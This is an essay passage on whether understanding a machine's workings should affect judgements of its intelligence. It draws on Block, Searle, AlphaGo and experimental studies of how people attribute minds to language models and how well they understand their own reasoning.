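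*On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) attacks the counterexample itself. Programmers often speed up a program by replacing calculations with stored results. Someone with a program that fully modelled a human mind could in principle convert it automatically into a table of Block's kind, without a team of writers. McDermott argues that if we credited the original program with mental states, we should credit the table with them too. A defender of Block can answer that any thinking happened while the replies were being worked out, and that the machine only retrieves them during the conversation. I find no flaw in that answer, but it makes the case against the machine depend on how its replies were produced rather than on the simplicity of the lookup.

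Block agreed that an account of intelligence has to consider where a reply comes from. He compared his machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

Block also imagined a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body. He was inclined to deny intelligence to this computer too, because it is computing trajectories and not doing philosophy. His reason for dismissing the table does not apply here, since nobody thought of the replies in advance. Without that reason, he comes close to arguing that the computer is not intelligent because it "only" computes trajectories, and that inference needs independent support.

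### The Chinese room

Searle meant his Chinese room argument to apply to every program, including one that works just as a mind does. In the thought experiment, which he described in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) and again in Scientific American (1990), he sits in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes and tell him which ones to put together. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, though he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He does everything a computer running the program would do, so he concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

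The most common response, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the system. He acts as the processor, and the whole arrangement of man, rules and symbols understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. McCarthy defended the systems reply in his *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990). He wrote that a man who had memorised the rules would be doing what computers do all the time, which is running an interpreter, a program that carries out the instructions of another program. An interpreter and the program it runs can have different properties. If you asked the man in English whether he understood Chinese, he would say no, but if you asked in Chinese, the reply would be yes. The thought experiment does not rule out that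 memorising the rules could produce a second mind, though Searle's supporters find this incredible.

Others proposed putting the room inside a robot, where some of the symbols would come from a camera and other symbols would move the robot's arms and legs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle replied that he would just be getting more symbols. He also pointed out that this proposal gives up the claim he was attacking, because it adds causal contact with the world to the program.

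In the brain simulator reply, a program reproduces the firing of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined doing this with water pipes and valves, and said that neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines, but he held that a thinking machine needs causal powers equal to the brain's and that a program supplies only a formal pattern. A simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, but a simulated addition is still an addition. The dispute depends on whether understanding is more like the storm or the addition, and Searle never identified the causal powers that would make it like the storm.

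His argument also provides no way to distinguish between machines. He stipulates perfect answers and allows any program, so nothing researchers could discover about a particular program would affect the argument.

### When the workings count against a machine

Block's example is more useful here, because copying and memorising come in degrees and leave evidence. ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by searching for keywords. It ranked "father" above "everybody", so if you typed that your father was afraid of everybody, it might ask what else came to mind when you thought of your father. Knowing this rule is a good reason to deny that ELIZA understood the sentence, because we can predict that it would respond in much the same way to a sentence with a quite different meaning if it also contained "father".

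Facts about a mechanism count against intelligence when they give us reason to expect failure on new cases. A stored answer is useless for a question that isn't on the list, and a program that depends on a superficial cue will go wrong when the cue is missing. The facts that a machine is mechanical, does arithmetic and can be explained by its designers give no such reason, because they are as true of machines that cope with new cases as of those that don't. Block's full table is an exception, since it would never meet a new case, but a machine containing such a table would be impossibly large.

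Language models can memorise. Millière and Buckner point out that neural networks can learn millions of labels that researchers have assigned to examples at random, even though there is no principle to discover. They therefore recommend first assuming that a model is merely retrieving answers, and then looking for evidence against this. A model with a trillion adjustable connections can't store 10⁵⁰ conversations, but it may well store the answers to a published exam.

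To test whether a neural network does more than memorize, researchers can train it on some combinations of words and test it on new combinations of the same words. In a set of exercises called SCAN, the network must turn commands into actions, so that "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. Networks at first did much worse on the new combinations, which fit critics' long-standing argument that they could not grasp structure. Later networks reached good or even perfect scores, some through changes to their design and others through different training.

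A network can also hold memorised answers and a general method at the same time. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes networks that learned to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. A network could develop a general method while its memorised answers still interfered, which hurt its performance on new sums until further training removed them. Someone who looked inside before then and found a lookup table would have been right that it was there, but would have missed the general method.

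### Move 37

The AI effect leads people to dismiss what they can follow, but they may also misjudge a move whose purpose they don't understand. In the second game of its March 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, at a stage when players usually prefer the third or fourth. Michael Redmond, a professional player commentating in English, called it a very strange move, and his fellow commentator thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to the program the previous autumn, called the move beautiful, and many people have since cited it as proof of machine creativity.

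AlphaGo combined a search through possible continuations with two neural networks, one that suggested moves and another that estimated who was winning. This partly met what McCarthy had asked for in 1997, because the program concentrated on promising moves. The network trained on human games estimated the chance of a person choosing move 37 at about one in ten thousand, but the search still selected it. The commentators correctly saw that the move was odd by human standards but mistakenly took this as a sign of error.

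Oddness is no sign of genius either. In the fourth game, AlphaGo responded badly to Lee's unexpected 78th move, then played a series of moves that again puzzled the commentators but really were bad, and Lee won. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote that the program made its mistake at move 79 but only realised it at around move 87. He then explained that by "realised" he just meant the output of the network that estimates who is winning. Because move 37 and the blunders had all puzzled people, they could tell them apart only by working out what each move did on the board.

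### Performance and competence

Millière and Rathkopf adopt the distinction between performance and competence, which the psychologist Chaz Firestone has applied to comparisons of people and machines. Performance is how well a system does on a task by some standard of success. Competence is its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without being competent, and a student who knows the material may fail from nerves. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers readily suspect machines of cheating but seldom ask whether something irrelevant to its competence made a machine fail.

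They call this neglect auxiliary oversight, and one of their examples concerns grammar. Researchers can ask a language model which is the better sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or they can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gives better results, because answering a question about grammar is a separate skill from following grammar, as it is for many people.

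Unequal conditions can have the same effect. In one comparison, people did better than language models on sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models were given only the test. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few worked examples before the test sentences, the models did as well as the people or better. The dispute over the ARC-AGI-3 harness was about a similar handicap.

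Millière and Rathkopf also criticise mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a machine isn't really competent if it reaches good results by a different method from ours. For example, they would count a network as competent at addition if it had a general method, even one that no human uses, but not if it had only memorised a list of sums. They agree that research must begin by comparing machines with human thought, the only undisputed example we have, but they see no reason why a machine must resemble people to count as competent.

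A sympathetic researcher can explain away any failure by blaming some irrelevant difficulty, and a dispute over analogies shows how hard it can be to tell which difficulties are irrelevant. Language models did well on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but their scores fell when researchers shuffled the order of the alphabet. Some took this to mean that the models had no general grasp of analogy. Others answered that the shuffled puzzles require counting through an unfamiliar list, which the models did poorly. Keeping one's place in the list is arguably part of solving the puzzle, and people have to do it too, though it is easier for them because they can look back at the shuffled alphabet. Researchers can at least test the excuse by giving the model a program that does the counting. If the model still gets the puzzles wrong, difficulty with counting does not explain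 its failure.

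## Experiments on how people judge machine minds

Joseph Weizenbaum began his 1966 paper on ELIZA with a prediction much like Turing's. He wrote that once someone explains a program plainly enough, "its magic crumbles away", and the observer thinks "I could have written that" and stops regarding it as intelligent. Both men relied on their own experience of how people react. Experimenters can test the prediction by explaining a machine to one group of people but not to another, then asking both groups about its mind.

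### Explaining a language model

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 470 US adults, recruited in November 2024, who had no programming experience and knew little about AI. Most watched a video of less than five minutes that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions. The rest watched no video.

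The machine video explained that models write by predicting one word after another. The tool video gave advice on using models. The companion video compared talking to a model with talking to a close friend and called models "social and intelligent beings".

Everyone then rated language models on 40 capacities, including remembering, having intentions and feeling tired, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). The researchers grouped capacities whose ratings were correlated, and called the groups cognitive, emotional and physiological. The table gives the mean ratings, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

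| Capacities | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.76 (2.61–2.91) | 2.40 (2.32–2.49) |
| Cognitive | 5.00 (4.85–5.14) | 4.47 (4.39–4.56) |
| Emotional | 2.15 (2.00–2.29) | 1.62 (1.54–1.71) |
| Physiological | 1.14 (0.91–1.38) | 1.12 (0.98–1.22) |

The companion video raised ratings of cognitive and emotional capacities by about half a point. The overall difference remained when Chen and colleagues left out five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers were not just repeating what they had heard.

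The machine video had no detectable effect on these ratings, even though it taught the fact that many critics use to argue that language models cannot think. People who saw no video gave a mean rating of 2.44 (2.28–2.59). The mean for the machine and tool groups together was about 2.38, calculated from the published averages.

Ratings of physiological capacities could hardly have fallen, because they were already close to 1. But cognitive ratings averaged 4.60 across all participants, so they had plenty of room to fall. The groups were large enough to detect a moderate effect, though a small one could have gone unnoticed.

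A bigger limitation is that the video taught viewers very little. Turing was describing someone who can explain and predict what a machine does. Viewers learned that a model picks a likely next word, but they could not have predicted its answer to a new question. The experiment is therefore evidence that people don't think less of a machine merely because they hear a mechanical description of it, but it is weak evidence about people who have mastered how a machine works.

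Mental capacities also differ from intelligence. Only one of the 40 items was "having intelligence", so opinions of the models' intelligence could have fallen without moving the average much. A brilliant machine that never felt anything would get a low average. The cognitive items come closer to measuring intelligence, but they include doing computations and remembering things, which people may grant to a machine while denying that it thinks.

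In August 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new participants, using ten of the capacities, and the companion video again raised ratings. This time participants also answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to travel from the mouth to the stomach. Each question came with a response from "Theta", an invented language model. Half of Theta's responses contradicted themselves. One said people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then mentioned a complete ban on diving there.

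Participants chose the same answer as Theta 85% of the time when its response was consistent and 62% of the time when it was not. Those who had seen the machine video agreed with inconsistent responses only 57% of the time (50–63%). Someone who ignored Theta and guessed would agree with it about half the time, so this group apparently gave the contradictory responses little weight. The group's overall agreement with Theta was about 75%, similar to everyone else's. The machine video seems to have made people read more critically without making them distrust the machine in general.

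Theta's bad answers may have lowered people's opinion of language models. In the tool group, participants who had already worked with Theta rated cognitive capacities at 4.79, compared with 5.33 for those who had not. The companion group showed a similar drop, but there was no clear drop across all groups combined. Still, anyone who has just watched a machine contradict itself has a good reason to think less of it, whether or not they know how it works.

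### Knowledge, magic and ability

People differ a great deal in how much they know about AI. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) used these differences in seven studies, reported in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. In one, 1,000 people took a 17-question test about AI. They also rated how magical AI seemed, how much awe they felt when thinking about it, and how capable it was of tasks such as composing a song or piloting a plane.

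People who knew more about AI found it less magical but more capable. On average, someone who got 15 questions right rated AI about 0.65 points less magical on a seven-point scale, and about 0.35 points more capable, than someone who got 10 right. People who knew less were more interested in AI products and services, even though they thought AI less capable and feared it more. But when the researchers asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all of them chose people who knew more about AI.

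Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept", and these results fit the emotional part of his prediction, since people who know more about AI feel less awe at it. But they also judge it more able to do difficult things, so if that is what "intelligent" means, they see more intelligence in it. The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of step 1 of the argument, in which understanding a machine makes it less impressive but doesn't make it seem less able.

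Tully and colleagues suggest that people who know little about AI take its success at certain tasks as a sign of human qualities. If a program can predict which jokes people will find funny, they may suppose that it has a sense of humour. Someone who knows about pattern matching can see how a program might do this without one. This resembles Hofstadter's change of mind about chess. It is reasonable to stop treating success as proof of a sense of humour, but the program might still have one.

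Another study supports the explanation. When participants considered tasks that seem to need distinctly human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, those who knew less about AI were more willing to leave the tasks to a machine. When other participants considered related tasks that seem not to need such qualities, such as checking a news outlet's facts, those who knew more about AI were more willing.

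However, the researchers measured what people already knew about AI instead of teaching them about it. People who learn about AI may differ from others in ways that also affect how easily they feel awe. In one study, people who did well on the AI test also tended to do well on a test of history, biology, geography and literature. A better test of Turing's remark would teach people enough to predict a model's answers and then ask them how intelligent they thought the model was.

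### What people think makes us human

Learning about machines can also change how people see themselves. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin examined this in *The AI Effect* (2023), which reports five studies with 5,111 participants in total. They distinguished attributes people think humans share with AI, such as using logic or language, from attributes people think only humans have, such as having a personality or holding beliefs.

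In one study, described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable traits of trees. They then rated how essential each of 20 attributes is to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctively human attributes, including morality and relationships. Another of the five studies found that mentioning advances in AI was enough to produce the effect.

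Santoro and Monin call their finding the AI Effect, but it differs from the older effect of the same name, which concerns what counts as intelligence. Their participants judged what is essential to being human. A person can come to see relationships as more essential without thinking less of logic, or of a machine that uses it.

The change in ratings isn't necessarily a mistake either, because "essential" can mean two things. If it means what sets humans apart, the ratings should depend on what humans are being compared with. Language sets us apart from trees, but less clearly from machines. If it means what a human life requires, learning about machines shouldn't change the ratings, just as breathing is no less essential to us because dogs breathe too.

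An article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) raises the possibility that people will get used to advances in AI and stop revising their idea of what it means to be human. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) found that after seeing responses from a language model, people rated their own agency (the ability to do things) and experience (the ability to feel) more highly than before, but considered both less uniquely human. This is some evidence that people don't simply redefine being human as whatever machines can't do.

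These findings are compatible, since someone may think that feeling is less unique to humans and also more essential to being human. But they suggest that people's views depend on how they encounter AI. Reading about its advances led people to put more weight on the traits they think machines lack, while seeing what a model wrote made them less sure that those traits are unique to humans.

### The same work under two labels

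Researchers can test for bias against machines more directly by showing everyone the same work and varying only who they say made it. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) asked representative samples of 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands to rate three slogans encouraging people to drink enough water. Some participants read that a marketing professional had written the slogans, and others read that AI-powered marketing software had.

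People rated the same slogans lower when they believed that AI had written them. About a quarter of participants accepted an invitation to suggest a slogan of their own. Believing that AI had written the originals reduced this share by 3.4 percentage points, an effect that came mainly from the Dutch participants.

Nobody in this experiment learned how the software worked, so understanding its workings can't explain its lower ratings. Turing's other explanation, that people dislike the idea of thinking machines, would fit the result better, as would ordinary experience of bad machine writing. Because every participant saw one label or the other, it is also unclear whether they marked down the software or gave the professional extra credit.

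What people say about a machine's work may not match how they treat it. Nikolova and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Abel and Johnson, in which 654 Americans read a short story written by GPT-4. Readers who believed ChatGPT wrote it rated it less authentic and less creative than readers who believed a person wrote it. But they spent just as long reading it and were willing to pay as much for the ending.

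People can reasonably value a story more because a person wrote it, just as they can prefer an original painting to a perfect copy. Rating a slogan as less persuasive because a machine wrote it is harder to defend when the poster wouldn't name the author. In a 2023 study of music and art, Millet and colleagues found that the bias against machine-made work was stronger among people who believed that only humans can be creative. If these people mark down a machine's work because of that belief, they will miss evidence against the belief.

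### The ELIZA effect

People make the opposite error when they credit a program with more understanding than it has because its output looks human. This is called the ELIZA effect, after Weizenbaum's program. Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, began typing to it and soon asked him to leave the room. Her reaction is consistent with his prediction that explanations destroy the magic, because she knew that ELIZA was a program but may not have known that it worked by finding keywords.

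Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, link the ELIZA effect to the much broader human habit of anthropomorphism. In a classic experiment by Heider and Simmel, people watched triangles and circles move around and interpreted the movement as pursuit, conflict and escape. Fluent language is a particularly strong cue that something has a mind, because until recently almost nothing except a person could hold a varied conversation. Freire and colleagues argue that people may respond to a computer as if it had a human mind even when they know it is a computer.

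The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think it important that the impression of talking to someone soon fades with ELIZA but can survive a long conversation with one of today's language models. Freire and colleagues reply that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that better performance might only strengthen the illusion.

That could happen, but it cannot be the whole case against a machine, because the same objection would apply to one that understood everything. Freire and colleagues accept that some of the credit people give to machines may be deserved. The term "ELIZA effect" covers only undeserved credit, so applying it to a language model requires evidence of what the model cannot do. In ELIZA's case, the program's keyword rules provided that evidence.

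Designers can also encourage people to see a mind in a machine. According to *AI-induced dehumanization*, people attribute a humanlike mind to machines that have social and emotional abilities, and this can lead them to see human employees as less human because they begin to judge people and machines by a similar standard.

### Belief in conscious chatbots

In 2023 Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 US adults how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences. About two-thirds answered above the lowest point on the scale. Someone who chose a point just above the lowest may only have been unwilling to rule out that ChatGPT has experiences, so the result doesn't mean that two-thirds of people think chatbots are conscious.

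The ratings that Chen and colleagues collected in August 2025 also suggest that belief was weak. Participants gave free will, thoughts, intentions, beliefs and self-awareness an average rating of 2.19 out of 7, even though a quarter of them had watched the companion video. The average doesn't show how they rated self-awareness, the item closest to consciousness. Neither set of answers shows what people think of the models released in 2026.

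People who see feelings in a chatbot don't necessarily rely on its judgement. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 participants to rate a language model's mental states and then make decisions they could revise after seeing a model's advice. Participants who rated the model as more intelligent followed its advice more, while those who attributed more experience to it, such as emotions, followed it less.

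These are correlations, but Chen and colleagues found something similar in an experiment. People who watched the companion video trusted language models' output less than people who watched the tool video (mean ratings of 4.31 and 4.77). Overrating a machine's feelings and overrating its competence are therefore separate mistakes, and a design that encourages one may discourage the other.

### When people underrate and overrate machines

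To show that people underrate or overrate a machine, researchers need to know both what people think of it and what it can do. They have no agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious, but they can check its answers to factual questions. Chen and colleagues knew which of Theta's answers were wrong.

Participants chose the same answer as Theta 80% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 71% when it was right. Not all of this agreement came from trusting Theta, because the researchers had chosen questions that few people could answer, and some participants may already have held the mistaken belief. But contradictions put people off and factual errors did not, so people are likely to overrate a machine that gives fluent, consistent answers on a subject they know little about.

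People are likely to underrate a machine's work when they know a machine made it and think the task calls for a distinctly human quality, such as creativity. The same person can mark down a chatbot's poem because a machine wrote it and then believe the chatbot's false account of digestion.

Knowing more about AI might help with both errors. People who know more about it tend to feel less awe of it. Tully and colleagues found that they also rate its abilities higher, and those ratings are probably more accurate, since machines can already do most of the tasks on the study's list. But comparing a machine with a person also requires knowing something about the person, and people tend to think they understand human decisions better than they do.

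## How well people understand their own thinking

People overestimate how well they understand things, from zippers to human decisions, until they try to explain them in detail. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002.

*Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, describes their procedure. Participants first learned what shallow, partial and deep understanding meant on a 7-point scale. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener, then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them. Next they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower. In *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) found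 the illusion again for devices in three studies with 607 participants.

Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimate their knowledge less for facts such as national capitals, for film plots, and for procedures such as cooking pasta than for how devices work. This suggests that the ratings don't fall simply because writing explanations is hard and makes people modest. Mills and Keil (2004) also report in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* that adults judge such knowledge much more accurately. Anyone who tries to recall a capital finds out at once whether they know it, whereas a vague picture of a zipper closing can feel like knowledge of how it closes.

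*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses the possibility that people also confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants instructions for pairing it with a phone, not an explanation of radio waves. People could easily make the same mistake about thinking, because they have spent their lives using their own minds and dealing with other people's.

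### Judges, recruiters and radiologists

Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, applied the procedure to decisions. In three experiments, each with about 400 people recruited online, some participants considered how a judge estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend if paroled, how a recruiter assesses job applicants from recorded interviews, or how a radiologist diagnoses arthritis from scans. Others considered an algorithm doing the same job. Half of each group rated their understanding straight away, and the other half first tried to explain the process in detail.

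| Who makes the decision | Mean rating without explaining first | Mean rating after explaining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 | 2.13 |
| Algorithm in the judge's place | 3.96 | 3.03 | 0.93 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 | 2.18 |
| Algorithm in the recruiter's place | 4.15 | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 | 1.75 |
| Algorithm in the radiologist's place | 3.17 | 2.61 | 0.56 |

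People claimed to understand the human better in all three cases, and trying to explain the process removed most of the gap for the judge and the radiologist. For the recruiter, a gap of 0.80 points remained, too large to attribute to chance. Many people have had job interviews, so they may really know more about recruiters than about recruiting software. Alternatively, trying to explain the process may not have removed the whole illusion.

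Bonezzi and colleagues conclude that the human and the algorithm are both black boxes. But the ratings in their study measure how well people feel they understand, and a rating of about 3 after a failed explanation could still be too high or too low. Checking this would require comparing the explanations with how judges actually decide, which nobody knows in detail.

The wording of the questions may also explain part of the drop. Participants rated how well they understood how the judge evaluates the risk. They could reasonably take that to be about the judge's reasons, such as a long criminal record or a lack of remorse, and feel confident. For the explanation, they had to describe the process in detail and write "GAP" wherever they got stuck. Some may then have noticed that they knew a judge's likely reasons but not how the judge gets from a file to an estimate. That would support the third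 step of the argument about human uniqueness, which supposes that people compare a machine's mechanism with their own reasons and overlook their own mechanism.

### Projecting one's own mind

Bonezzi and colleagues propose that people start from their own sense of how they would make a decision and project it onto other people more than onto algorithms. They tested this in two ways.

In one experiment, 400 participants read either that predicting reoffending is rather easy and ordinary people are good at it, or that it is very difficult and ordinary people are bad at it. Those told it was easy thought they better understood how they would do it themselves (4.53 against 3.98). They also claimed to understand a judge better (4.64 against 3.76), but not an algorithm (3.96 against 3.99). Participants' ratings of how well they understood themselves correlated more strongly with their ratings for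 the judge (.760) than with those for the algorithm (.478), on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

Another 400 people took part in the second test, which used the radiologist. Those who first wrote about how fundamentally they differed from a radiologist rated their understanding at 3.25, compared with 4.17 for those who had not. Trying to explain the diagnosis then lowered their ratings by only 0.36 points, compared with 1.06 for the others. Writing about how they differed from an algorithm had no clear effect on how well people said they understood it.

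Each test has a possible explanation other than projection. Participants who read that ordinary people are good at predicting reoffending could have drawn a conclusion about judges directly, since judges are people. Anyone who lists their differences from a radiologist will probably think of the years of medical training, which is a good reason to claim less understanding. Still, projection explains both results, while each alternative explains only one. Projection is probably not the only cause, since Bonezzi and colleagues note that some of the illusion remained when they disrupted it.

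Feeling that we understand how someone decides can affect how much we trust the decision. *Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box* describes an experiment in which people imagined failing a video interview. They trusted a recruiter's decision more than an algorithm's (4.05 against 2.88), and a statistical analysis linked a little over a third of this difference to the feeling that they understood the recruiter better.

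*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports five experiments with 2,699 participants. People also overestimated how well they understood doctors' decisions in these experiments. They believed they understood doctors better than algorithms, which made them more reluctant to use the algorithms. Brief explanations of how an algorithm reaches its decisions made people more willing to use it. A further study found that such explanations also worked in Google advertisements for an app that detects skin cancer.

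Explaining how the program worked did not put people off, just as the video explaining language models did not. But people can be willing to use a program without seeing intelligence in it. The explanations may have worked by giving people a new illusion of understanding, since a few sentences can hardly give a patient a detailed grasp of how a program classifies a mole.

### Reasons people give for their choices

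Projection is harmful mainly when people don't know how they made their own decisions. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that they mostly don't. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop examined four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

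Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain their own behaviour much as an outsider would, by picking a plausible cause. In a related study, students assessed a job applicant after reading a file that did or did not mention certain details, such as her being attractive or having spilled coffee during her interview. The students' reports of how much each detail had influenced them agreed closely with the guesses of people who had never assessed her. For most of the judgements, the reports did not match the details' actual influence.

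The stockings example is weaker evidence than it looks. A shopper who said the last pair felt softer may have been telling the truth. If the pair seemed softer because it came last, softness was the shopper's reason, but the shopper did not know why it seemed softer.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues got round this difficulty by asking people to explain choices they had not made. Their 120 participants chose the more attractive face from each of 15 pairs of photographs of women, and sometimes had to say why while holding the photograph. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected. Participants noticed immediately in only about 13% of these cases. One man explained his choice by saying he liked earrings, although the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any.

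The researchers call this failure to notice the switch choice blindness. People could have had a reason for their original choice and still missed the switch, because the faces were fairly similar and nothing depended on the decision. It is more telling that they explained switched choices with about as much confidence, detail and emotion as real ones. If people normally explained a choice by remembering how they had made it, the two kinds of explanation would probably differ more.

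Some striking confabulations, meaning sincere but invented explanations, come from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In these patients the left half, which usually controls speech, cannot see what appears on the left of the visual field. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one patient a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken, and his left hand chose a shovel, which matched the snow. He explained that the claw went with the chicken, "and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed".

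His speaking left hemisphere had never seen the snow, so his explanation of the shovel was an invention, yet he showed no sign of guessing. His explanation of the chicken was probably right. He gave the two together, with no sign that he trusted one less, so a person's confidence in an explanation is poor evidence that it is true. But ordinary brains have the connection between hemispheres that his lacked, so the case doesn't show how often people with intact brains invent their reasons.

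### What people can report accurately

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that how accurately people report their thinking depends on what the researcher asks for and when. While working on a problem, people can accurately say what they are attending to. Someone multiplying 36 by 24 aloud might say "720", then "144", then "864", and an observer can check that these are the steps of a sound method. If a researcher asks later why they did something, the answer may depend on information they never attended to, in which case they will guess. Much of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence came from questions like this.

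Even a perfect think-aloud report includes only the steps in someone's thinking. A person doing multiplication can't say how the answer to 6 times 4 came to mind. People also have to think aloud during the task, while most everyday explanations come afterwards, so Ericsson and Simon's defence of these reports covers only a small part of what people claim to know about themselves.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence about the reports people make after choosing, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices, each between two homes to rent or, in another study, two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, which for the homes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them.

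The researchers used the choices to work out how much each attribute really mattered. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20. A home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen is worth 0.715 to them, and one that scores 0.4 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen is worth 0.48, so they should choose the first. With 100 choices, a computer can search for the weights that best account for the person's picks. It can also test whether the person was using a shortcut, such as deciding by a single attribute or counting all the relevant attributes equally.

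The weights people reported correlated with the fitted weights at an average of .80 and .86 in two studies of homes and .57 in the study of films. About half the participants choosing homes had used a single attribute, so they only had to name it. Without them, the averages were still .75 and .82. Few participants in the film study had used a single attribute, and excluding them gave an average of .52.

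To test Nisbett and Wilson's idea that people explain themselves as an outsider would, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' correlations were lower than the choosers' by .17 for homes and .25 for films. Choosers with more experience of picking homes or films were no more accurate than the others, which makes it less likely that choosers relied on other knowledge of themselves, such as memories of past homes, instead of introspection.

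The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. The scientists expected a correlation of .44 on average, and only three predicted one as high as .80. Specialists can evidently underestimate how well people know themselves, perhaps because the famous experiments in their field are about failures of self-knowledge.

People were much less accurate about how they had combined the attributes to make a choice than about what had mattered to them. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which of three shortcuts they had and hadn't used, about two to three times the rate expected from guessing. The experts predicted this part of the results well.

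These conditions favoured self-knowledge. People were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, the table listed every attribute, and the questionnaire covered the same attributes. It could not have revealed an influence that wasn't on the list, and nobody would have listed the influence in the stocking study. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, found a weaker match, with an average correlation of .39 between two measures of the weights. Even so, replacing the weights inferred from parents' choices with their stated weights would have changed only about 16% of the choices.

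The two sets of findings are compatible. People often know which considerations they weighed, at least when they did so deliberately and recently. They are bad at detecting influences they never thought of as reasons, and they may not notice when they are defending a choice they did not make. Nothing in this research suggests that they can observe the mechanism that produces their thoughts. The second step of the argument, that people overestimate their understanding of human thought, is therefore well supported as a claim about mechanisms but needs qualifying as a claim about reasons.

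### Whether a double standard is fair

In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to driving a car without its owner's consent and received a six-year sentence. The court had considered a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that rated him a high risk. Loomis appealed because the company kept secret how the program worked out its scores. The state's supreme court ruled against him in 2016. Bonezzi and colleagues cite the case to point out that nobody can inspect how a judge arrives at an estimate of risk either.

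People hold algorithms to a higher standard of explanation than humans. In three further experiments from the *Supplemental Materials*, about 600 participants rated how strongly they agreed that a decision-maker should have to explain what information it used and how it weighed that information. They agreed more strongly for an algorithm than for a judge (5.79 against 5.17 out of 7), a recruiter (5.66 against 4.73) or a radiologist (5.77 against 5.43). They also wanted explanations from the humans, so the double standard is a matter of degree.

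The philosopher John Zerilli and his colleagues have argued that it is unjustified to hold algorithms to a stricter standard of explanation than people. They point out that people often invent reasons for their decisions after the fact, so it should be enough for an algorithm to give reasons of the same kind, without a complete account of its workings. Bonezzi and colleagues add that algorithms often make better decisions than people, so a stricter rule for algorithms could leave us relying on human decisions merely because we imagine that we understand them.

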